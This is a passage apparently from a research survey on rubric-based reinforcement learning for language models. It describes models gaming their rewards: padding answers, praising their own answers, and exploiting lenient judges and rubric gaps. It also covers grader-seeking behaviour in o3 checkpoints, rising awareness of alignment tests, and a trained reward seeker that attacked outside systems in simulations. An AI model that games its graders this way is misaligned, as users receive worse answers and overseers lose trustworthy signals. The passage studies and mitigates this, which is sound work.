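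*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes a blind comparison that comes closer to human judgment without a rubric than the study of research plans did. Three evaluators with research experience compared 30 pairs of reports, one by a rubric-trained research agent and one by DR Tulu, a similar agent of the same size. The rubric-trained agent won 12 comparisons, lost 8 and tied 10. If the two agents were equally good, one or the other would still win at least 12 of the 20 comparisons that weren't ties about half the time.

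## Training runs that exploit rubrics

Most of the training gains described so far are rises in a judge's score, which can come from better answers, judge errors or rubric gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tried to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, with model-written rubrics from RubricHub. They used physicians' rubrics only for testing.

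The researchers trained on each subject twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in their main training runs. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run.

### Checking the judge with a panel

A panel of three models that had no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, rechecked the training judge's marks. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. It wrongly credited 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science ones, which accounted for most of its mistakes.

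Those figures describe a judge before training starts. To measure how much of the later gain is false, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but did not mark as met 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

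Take four criteria from the fever rubric and suppose the marks change like this between two checkpoints:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, earlier | Training judge, now | Panel models that accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol or ibuprofen at the packet dose | 7 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Call 111 or a GP if a rash appears | 8 | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Keep offering drinks | 3 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
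| Check on her during the night | 2 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |

The second criterion is not counted because it is not new. The new credit has a total weight of 7 + 3 + 2 = 12. All three panel members reject credit with a weight of 7, so the exploitation rate is 7/12, or 58%. Requiring all three to reject makes the measure cautious, since the rate would be 9/12, or 75%, if two rejections were enough.

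*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure called the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and one stronger judge rejects. If the stronger judge rejected only the dose criterion here, the overclaim fraction would be 1/4. It measures how inflated the score is at a given moment, whereas the exploitation rate measures how much of the latest gain is inflation.

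With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for things that no panel model found in the answers. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, repeated the weak-judge pattern in medicine, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

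A rising rate does not quite prove that exploitation is growing. The rate is a share of new credit, so it also rises when real improvements become rare and most of the remaining credit comes from the judge scoring borderline answers inconsistently. But the rewards also diverged in the medical run with the weak judge. The training judge's reward kept climbing, while the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

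The result was similar on HealthBench, with physicians' rubrics and another judge, GPT-4.1. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was at 31.6% at step 450. Training with the weak judge still improved the final score by about 6 points, compared with about 10 for the strong judge.

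The researchers also compared the models' marks with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria per subject on another set of answers. They scored each model by averaging its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B was in the same range, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel rejects a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's new credit, but the experts' marks give no reason to assume that the panel is right. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because the experts' marks and HealthBench both support it.

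### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of incorrect new credit from the four runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the training judge's and the panel's explanations for their marks, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups of nearly equal size. The examples in this table are invented.

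| Kind of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends paracetamol at the packet dose for her age | "Give her some paracetamol" |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had said it | 34.6% | Says to check on her during the night | "Keep a close eye on her" |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Says that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children | "Some medicines have rare side effects in children" |

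In the most common pattern, about a third of all cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. In another sixth, the answer made the right recommendation but left out the reason or qualification that the criterion required.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much incorrect credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from the difficulty of applying rubrics rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. This is plausible because all three types involve being too lenient with a vague answer. However, a single pair of models explained and classified every case, and their biases could make the proportions look more similar than they are.

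### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and let the model write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they take the rubric away and compute how likely the same model would have been to write those same answers without it. For each answer *o*, the gap is

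$$\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)$$

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric in view and 0.45 without it, the gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or about −0.29. As the average gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers are coming to resemble the ones it writes when it can read the criteria.

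With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but with the weak judge it stopped closing partway through or widened again. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

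The researchers tested two ways the signal might mislead. The gap could close because the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, but the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. Longer answers don't explain the result either, since answers grew most in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stalled. In medicine, those answers grew to 4.1 times their original length.

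Stopping at the best checkpoint would have improved panel reward only slightly in these experiments. Across the three model sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of panel reward, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13%. The gap also uses answers written to the rubric as its ideal, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

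To look for rubric gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare two sets of answers to 500 questions, one from the original medical model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

A majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric on 432 questions. On 304 of these, or 70%, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The reverse happened on 8.

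In the comparison without the rubric, each panel model read the two answers in both orders and rated each from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings. The last column comes from a repeat with HealthBench questions.

| | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
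| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Judge errors cannot explain the contradiction, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts. Showing them the rubric changed what they counted.

A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The science model trained with the strong judge came closest to matching the original model, but it won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the self-internalization gap kept closing until the end of training, so it did not reveal the decline in quality.

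On HealthBench, verdicts with and without the rubric conflicted less. Among questions that had a clear winner both times, the panel's majority favoured the trained model on 68% with the physicians' rubrics and the original on 57% without them. The trained model won with the rubric but lost without it on 33% of questions, compared with 70% for the model-written rubrics. Physicians' rubrics may leave smaller gaps, but the questions were also different, and the trained model's answers had grown less on them. Nobody trained on the physicians' rubrics here, so the result doesn't show how well they would hold up as a reward.

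Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a point estimate. A fixed rubric is one estimate of what makes an answer good, and a model trained on it for long enough also fits the estimate's errors.

### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria 8.6%, and criteria that fit neither group the rest. On HealthBench, where physicians could give criteria negative weights, presence-based criteria carried 76.1% and absence-based criteria 22.5%. The next table breaks down the medical rubrics by type of criterion and shows how often the strong-judge model met each type before and after training.

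| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Uses a certain style or format | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety warning | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
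| Leaves out something unwanted | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no false statements | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety warnings increased most. The share of criteria for these warnings that the model met more than doubled, but the panel's rating for safety fell slightly. Adding a line about consulting a doctor easily earns points but doesn't make the rest of the advice safer.

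Overall, the model met 27.6% of presence-based criteria before training and 42.5% after it, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Any successful training would have raised presence-based criteria most, because they had nearly all the weight and the most room for improvement. The pattern is more suspicious because the answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The reward had no penalty for length, unlike the reward Goel and colleagues used for research plans.

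The researchers then tested whether these changes occurred together. On hard questions, a model both meets fewer criteria and makes more mistakes, so comparing all the answers at once would be misleading. The researchers instead subtracted each question's average before calculating correlations, so that each question was compared only with itself at other stages of training. Meeting presence-based criteria then had a correlation of 0.53 with length, 0.44 with the number of factual claims, 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims, and −0.01 with the share of claims that were incorrect.

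Judging by the last two figures, the model's answers that met more criteria contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims overall. The share of claims that were false stayed about the same. A patient who reads three times as many claims will still encounter more false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that these correlations do not establish a cause. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated within each question. To show that the shortage of absence-based criteria caused the decline, someone would have to change the share of those criteria and train again. The researchers also trained only one model per setting, so their margins of error cover differences between questions but not variation between training runs. All the trained models were small by the standards of 2026.

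### Do judges without a rubric deserve to be the standard?

The claim that training made the answers worse depends on the verdicts the panel gave without the rubric. Those verdicts are worth taking seriously because the panel's three models, each from a different developer, agreed on the direction of the overall change. The panel also strongly preferred the shorter answers, even though language models acting as judges tend to favour long ones.

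The instructions weakened that bias, however. "Rubric-free" here means that the judges did not have the question's own rubric, but they still rated five general dimensions before giving an overall score. Two of these, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The scale for factual correctness uses the number of errors rather than the error rate, and five or more errors earn the lowest rating, so it is harder on answers with more claims. The prompt also told the judges to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. These instructions are sensible, but they penalise almost exactly the ways in which the trained model's answers differed from the original's. A prompt that emphasised completeness might have produced a smaller preference for the original, or none.

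The panel also rates accuracy without checking sources. In Farrow and colleagues' study of planted errors, GPT-4.1 often missed wrong doses and called real citations fabricated. Newer judges probably do better, but nobody has measured how well the panel's three judges spot false medical claims in long answers.

The biggest omission is that no doctor or patient compared the answers from before and after training, although experts' marks support the panel's use of individual criteria. The closest human evidence is Goel and colleagues' study, in which experts usually preferred the trained model's research plans despite finding them less clear and less feasible. But those experts could see the rubrics, so their preference does not refute the panel's judgment.

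People can check some parts of the verdict without much trust in any judge. Anyone can confirm that the answers nearly tripled in length, and a doctor could check a sample of the claims. Whether the extra coverage is worth the added reading and errors depends on the reader, and a frightened parent at night would probably prefer the shorter answer. A verdict without the rubric is best used as a warning. When it contradicts the rubric on 70% of questions, a developer should have people read the answers before training any further.

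### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a model is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

$$\text{reward}=\text{rubric score}+0.5\,b$$

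where *b* is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers can track the two parts separately. If the reward rises while the rubric score stalls or falls, the model is exploiting the bonus.

Researchers planted four biases: favoured words, a rigid three-part format, warm closing phrases, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias separately, once on HealthBench's medical questions and once on general instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias. In one run it began repeating words like "empower", and in another it began ending medical answers with "feel free".

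Exploitation began at very different times. The researchers date it from the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that have the feature both pass set thresholds. They also used an odds ratio to measure whether the feature went together with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If the feature appears in 20 of 100 good answers and 10 of 100 poor ones, the odds are 20/80 and 10/90, so the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

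| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Models adopted a feature sooner when it already accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answer, before the bonus has much effect. This pattern comes from only six runs, and how often a feature appears probably matters too. Exploitation did not occur in the runs with warm closings on instruction tasks or the rigid format on medical questions. The researchers think the behaviour was too rare in these two runs for the model to find it in time.

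If this is right, a model learns to exploit the least noticeable biases first. A model's praise for its own answer is easy to spot in a log, but a judge that slightly overrates thoroughness is more dangerous because thorough answers often are better, so real and false gains look the same for a while.

The damage also varied by bias. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. Models trained with a planted bias scored 44.4 when it rewarded favoured words, 43.2 when it rewarded warm closings and 36.1 when it rewarded self-praise, so only the self-praise model scored below the untrained one. A bonus of 0.5 is large, though, and a real judge's biases would usually be weaker and mixed together.

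Some of the exploiting models scored no lower on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares pairs of answers. The one that learned self-praise on instruction tasks scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the learned habits also appeal to that test's judge. This is another reason not to treat a model's overall verdict as the truth.

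Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers to guess the shortcut, then narrows down the step at which the shortcut spread. Its errors over the six runs totalled 120 steps, and checking a run cost about five cents. General coding agents given the same logs had total errors of between 198 and 420 steps. A simpler monitor that looked at samples from 16 training steps, one at a time, missed three of the six cases. All the planted shortcuts left obvious traces in the text, and a model that drifts towards slightly vaguer claims would be harder to catch.

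Self-praise also appears without a planted reward. In Wang and colleagues' *OPD Before RL*, one model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. After 600 steps, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric score can't be used to distinguish answers that contain the requested work from answers that only include a claim that they do.

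### Reports from frontier developers

Large developers have published less about how their models respond to rubrics than about how they respond to graders in general, but some of their design choices suggest that they have met the same problems. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on creative writing and similar tasks by having the model compare its own answers using rubrics. These included rules against opening with praise and against justifying the answer, which would block two easy ways of flattering a judge.

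*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, examines whether models act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. The researchers made two copies of each of several checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents which said that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents that said the reverse. If the first copy then used the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the 30-point gap would measure how much the model favors what graders reward over what the leadership prefers.

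The gap grew as o3's training progressed. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small. In a separate example, a late checkpoint answered 4 to a request for a random odd number that came with a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones.

A model can think about its grader without exploiting it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during the same kind of training, while the observed rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic write that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking. They found that a large model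 deliberately trained on 80 exploitable tasks would attack outside systems in simulations to get a better score.

Mahmoud and colleagues' small models probably learned to exploit the rubrics without inferring that rubrics existed. A model that can infer its grader's criteria could exploit them further and raise its score substantially. When the researchers included the medical rubrics in their untrained model's instructions, the panel scored its answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 when the model received only the questions.

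## Changes that make rubrics harder to exploit

PaperBench hides its rubrics from the agents it tests, but hiding a rubric gives little protection in training, because the model learns from its scores what earns reward. Researchers have therefore tried changing how criteria turn into a score, which criteria a rubric contains, and which of them count at each training step.

### When easy criteria make up for a hard one

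Suppose a parent writes only "My baby has a fever". The baby's age matters most, because a fever in a very young baby can be an emergency. Suppose also that a short reply covers only the urgent points, while a long reply covers everything except age.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age, or says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 7 | met | not met |
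| Lists other warning signs | 4 | met | met |
| Says to keep offering feeds | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains what causes fevers | 3 | not met | met |
| **Weighted sum** | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| **Grouped score** | 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The judge marks every criterion correctly, and the rubric includes the one that matters. The long reply scores higher because three easy criteria are together worth more than the hard one. Giving age a larger weight would reverse this result, but medical rubrics for training often have about 30 criteria, so they offer many more easy points.

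The last row uses the scoring rule from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The rule groups related criteria and awards a group's combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Here the first two criteria form an urgency group worth 11 points, and the other three form a home-care group worth 9. The long reply gets no points for its warning signs because it fails the other urgency criterion.

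Grouping also changes what a model gains by improving. If the model meets each criterion independently with probability *p*, a small improvement on criterion *i* in group *k* raises the expected score at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

where *W* is a group's weight. Say the model lists warning signs 90% of the time but deals with age only 20% of the time. Under the weighted sum, progress on age pays 1.75 times as much as equal progress on warning signs (7 against 4). Under grouping it pays 4.5 times as much (0.9 against 0.2).

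The paper's full method, ProRubric, has a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. One rubric, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, went from 32 criteria to four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. Scores still add up across groups, so an answer that fails the group on recognising an emergency can earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

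### Testing grouped criteria

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is their term for the score on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on the 34 shared criteria that physicians wrote, which check, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not score the training answers, judged both.

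| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
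| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Changing only the scoring rule recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria recovered almost none. ProRubric did no better than a single overall rating, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had already used. Partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The benefit seems to come from not rewarding each criterion separately, which a developer can do without building groups.

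Missing criteria mattered too. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly matching the result from grouping. They exclude this criterion from ProRubric because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria check. Still, the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed gaps in the rubric for the same kind of decline. With the added criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1.

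Every version scored below the untrained model on appropriateness. The best compromise in these runs combined ProRubric with a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. Imitation did better on this test. A copy trained on sampled answers, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 for appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, the 8B version lost 12 points on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Imitation also requires training on complete model-written answers, which act as a kind of reference answer.

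These results depend heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks agreed with physicians' at an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable stand-in for one physician, but its marks are not definitive. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the training methods in nearly the same order. Without a rubric, however, the two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model in 80% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%.

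Grouping can also lead to judge errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the most common error was giving credit for a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it. ProRubric's judge returns one verdict for a whole paragraph. A program could avoid this error by collecting a separate verdict on each criterion and then applying the all-or-nothing rule itself.

ProRubric suits some tasks better than others. In science, its rewritten groups of criteria recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2. In writing, the ordinary weighted sum had already raised appropriateness by 16 points. On ResearchQA, which rewards exhaustive coverage of a research topic, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum.

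### Checking a reward before training

The same paper includes an inexpensive test that any developer could run first. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
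| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, adding a name to an answer raised its score eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. The failure clauses penalized the needless test heavily, although no original criterion had forbidden it. But even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice, which an answer could recover by naming one more item.

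### Adjusting scores for length

OpenAI now penalises long answers when it reports HealthBench results, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which cites the company's GPT-5.5 system card and its paper on HealthBench Professional. The reported rate is 1.47 points for every 500 characters, relative to an answer of 2,000 characters. For an answer of *L* characters, that gives

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-1.47\times\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

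Applying this rate to the models above gives a rough idea of its effect. These figures are calculated from average lengths and are not published scores.

| Model | Raw coverage | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 23.7 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 3.6 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 16.3 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 12.1 |
| ProRubric with a moderate drift penalty | 30.5 | 22.0 |

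After the length adjustment, the weighted-sum model goes from 5.5 points ahead of the untrained model to 20 points behind it. A penalty rate chosen for ordinary answers may be too harsh for answers of nearly 12,000 characters, but the raw scores clearly don't account for how much text the model used to gain the extra points.

A length adjustment penalizes padding, which the rubric otherwise doesn't, and needs no expert or reference answer. But it penalizes useful and useless text alike. In the training runs, halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% and left appropriateness almost unchanged, so the shorter answers had the same faults. The penalty is also small compared with the value of a typical criterion. If a rubric has 11 equal criteria, each is worth about 9 points, so meeting one more offsets the penalty for about 3,100 extra characters.

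### A catalogue of faults

A developer can also check the rubric itself for faults before using it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine faults, derived from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The examples here are invented.

| Fault | Example in a fever rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives clear advice" |
| Nothing to check against | "Gives the correct dose", with no dose stated |
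| Bundled requirements | One mark for the drug, the dose and the warning signs together |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about when to call for help |
| Too rigid | Accepts only paracetamol when ibuprofen would also do |
| Redundant | "Mentions fluids" and "advises drinking" |
| Hackable | "Gives at least ten tips" |
| Misaligned | "Cites three studies", in a reply to a worried parent |
| Miscalibrated weights | +8 for tidy headings, +2 for when to call for help |

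The first three flaws make judge errors more likely. A missing or hackable criterion leaves a gap in the rubric, and the remaining four flaws make even a perfect judge reward the wrong things.

To test whether a program could detect these faults, the researchers inserted them into 60 expert-written rubrics for office and programming tasks. They measured each rubric with 17 statistics, including how many of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 considered each criterion essential. A simple classifier then identified the inserted fault correctly 75.0% of the time, choosing from the eight faults other than miscalibrated weights. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct 56.7% of the time when it read the rubrics. The comparison favours the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original; a developer with a new rubric has no such original. Claude also had to recognise undamaged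 rubrics, and it called only 18% of them healthy.

The undamaged rubrics also had problems. In 10 of the 48 that the researchers could check for this, the experts gave more points to criteria that the simulated panel considered less essential. An answer could also fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion in a rubric and keep 95% of the score on average. This is less serious than it may seem, because failing any one criterion in a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria leaves the same score. No human experts confirmed the panel's votes, so the 10 rubrics are candidates for review rather than proven mistakes.

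The catalogue treats bundled requirements as a fault, while ProRubric bundles them on purpose. Aich and colleagues also found that merging criteria made a rubric look more relevant on one of their statistics, so a system optimising that statistic would drift towards long compound criteria. They didn't train a model on repaired rubrics, so it is unknown how much fixing these faults would reduce exploitation.

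### Searching for missing criteria

*Rubricon* looks for gaps in a rubric by having models write answers that might expose them. GPT-5.1 first drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria to that rubric, drawing on the other drafts and the question. Next, a model writes deliberately bad answers whose defects the rubric might miss, and a reviewer who can't see the rubric lists those defects. Another model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer lists what is still missing. The system turns these findings into new criteria, then removes any criteria that weak answers meet more often than strong ones, or that an evasive answer could meet.

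The researchers checked the result by ranking eight models' answers twice, once with the generated rubrics and once with experts' rubrics for the same tasks. The average correlation between the two rankings rose across four benchmarks.

| Stage | Correlation | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After borrowing from other drafts and rereading the question | 0.362 | 24.6 |
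| After probing with bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After probing for omissions | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing weak criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round of additions and removals | 0.428 | 32.3 |
| All five drafts merged | 0.402 | 103.2 |

Using concrete bad answers helped, but rereading the question had no measurable effect. Merging all five drafts produced a rubric that was three times as long as the finished one and performed slightly worse. With a modest correlation of 0.428, the generated rubrics still often rank answers differently from the experts' rubrics.

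The removal step may also create gaps. In one example, a user's friend has severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. The system classified some criteria as shallow and deleted them, including those against reassuring the user that home care is safe and against giving advice that could increase the risk. The remaining criteria ranked the eight existing models more like the physicians' rubric did. But a model in training could learn to make the mistakes that the deleted criteria forbade without losing reward. A rubric for training may therefore need some criteria that every current model already meets.

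Qwen3.5-9B was trained on HealthBench questions with either Rubricon's rubrics or those of the best rival method. On 500 other questions with physicians' rubrics, the Rubricon-trained model scored 73.9% and the other 70.8%. It also led by 2.7 and 3.5 points under two judges not used in training. This is good evidence of better coverage of what physicians list. The test doesn't measure exploitation, because physicians' rubrics have gaps too, and the study did not train a model on those rubrics for comparison.

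Rubricon can use experts' answers where they exist, as they did for HealthBench. The researchers treated these answers as examples rather than ideals because the answers scored poorly on the physicians' own rubrics. They also tried turning differences between a model's answer and an expert's reference answer into criteria. They dropped the idea because the new criteria required the expert's particular choices and would have penalised other good answers. They recommend that experts review every generated rubric, which brings back some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

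### Attacking the rubric first

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes a rubric only after an attack on it succeeds. One model writes an answer meant to get full marks despite a serious defect. A judge confirms the full marks, and a second judge confirms that the defect is real and harmful. Another model then revises the rubric, which must give the bad answer a lower score and pass a review. The cycle repeats up to seven times. For example, the first rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only for Paris, so it gave full marks to an answer that placed Paris in Asia.

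On pairs of answers where the better one was known, rubrics written directly from the question chose correctly 70.1% of the time, and RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The method therefore needs an attacker that writes full answers with deliberate defects. RubricArmor barely lengthened the rubrics (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average on one benchmark), so most of the improvement came from better wording.

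*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the nearest rival at 74.0%, draws its criteria from differences among strong answers. The reasoning is that training soon pushes a model past mediocre answers. A criterion that every good answer meets then no longer affects which answers training encourages, so the rubric needs to separate excellent answers from good ones.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 questions with rubrics from each method. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a model compares pairs of answers. It has two scores, a plain win rate and one that controls for length. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

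| Training rubrics | Plain win rate | Win rate with length controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written directly from the question | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

Controlling for length removed about three-quarters of the gain from *Chasing the Tail* and three-fifths of the gain from RubricArmor. RubricArmor still leads its rival by 1.7 points. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that its rubrics are harder to exploit, since the researchers did not measure how much either model exploited its rubric during training.

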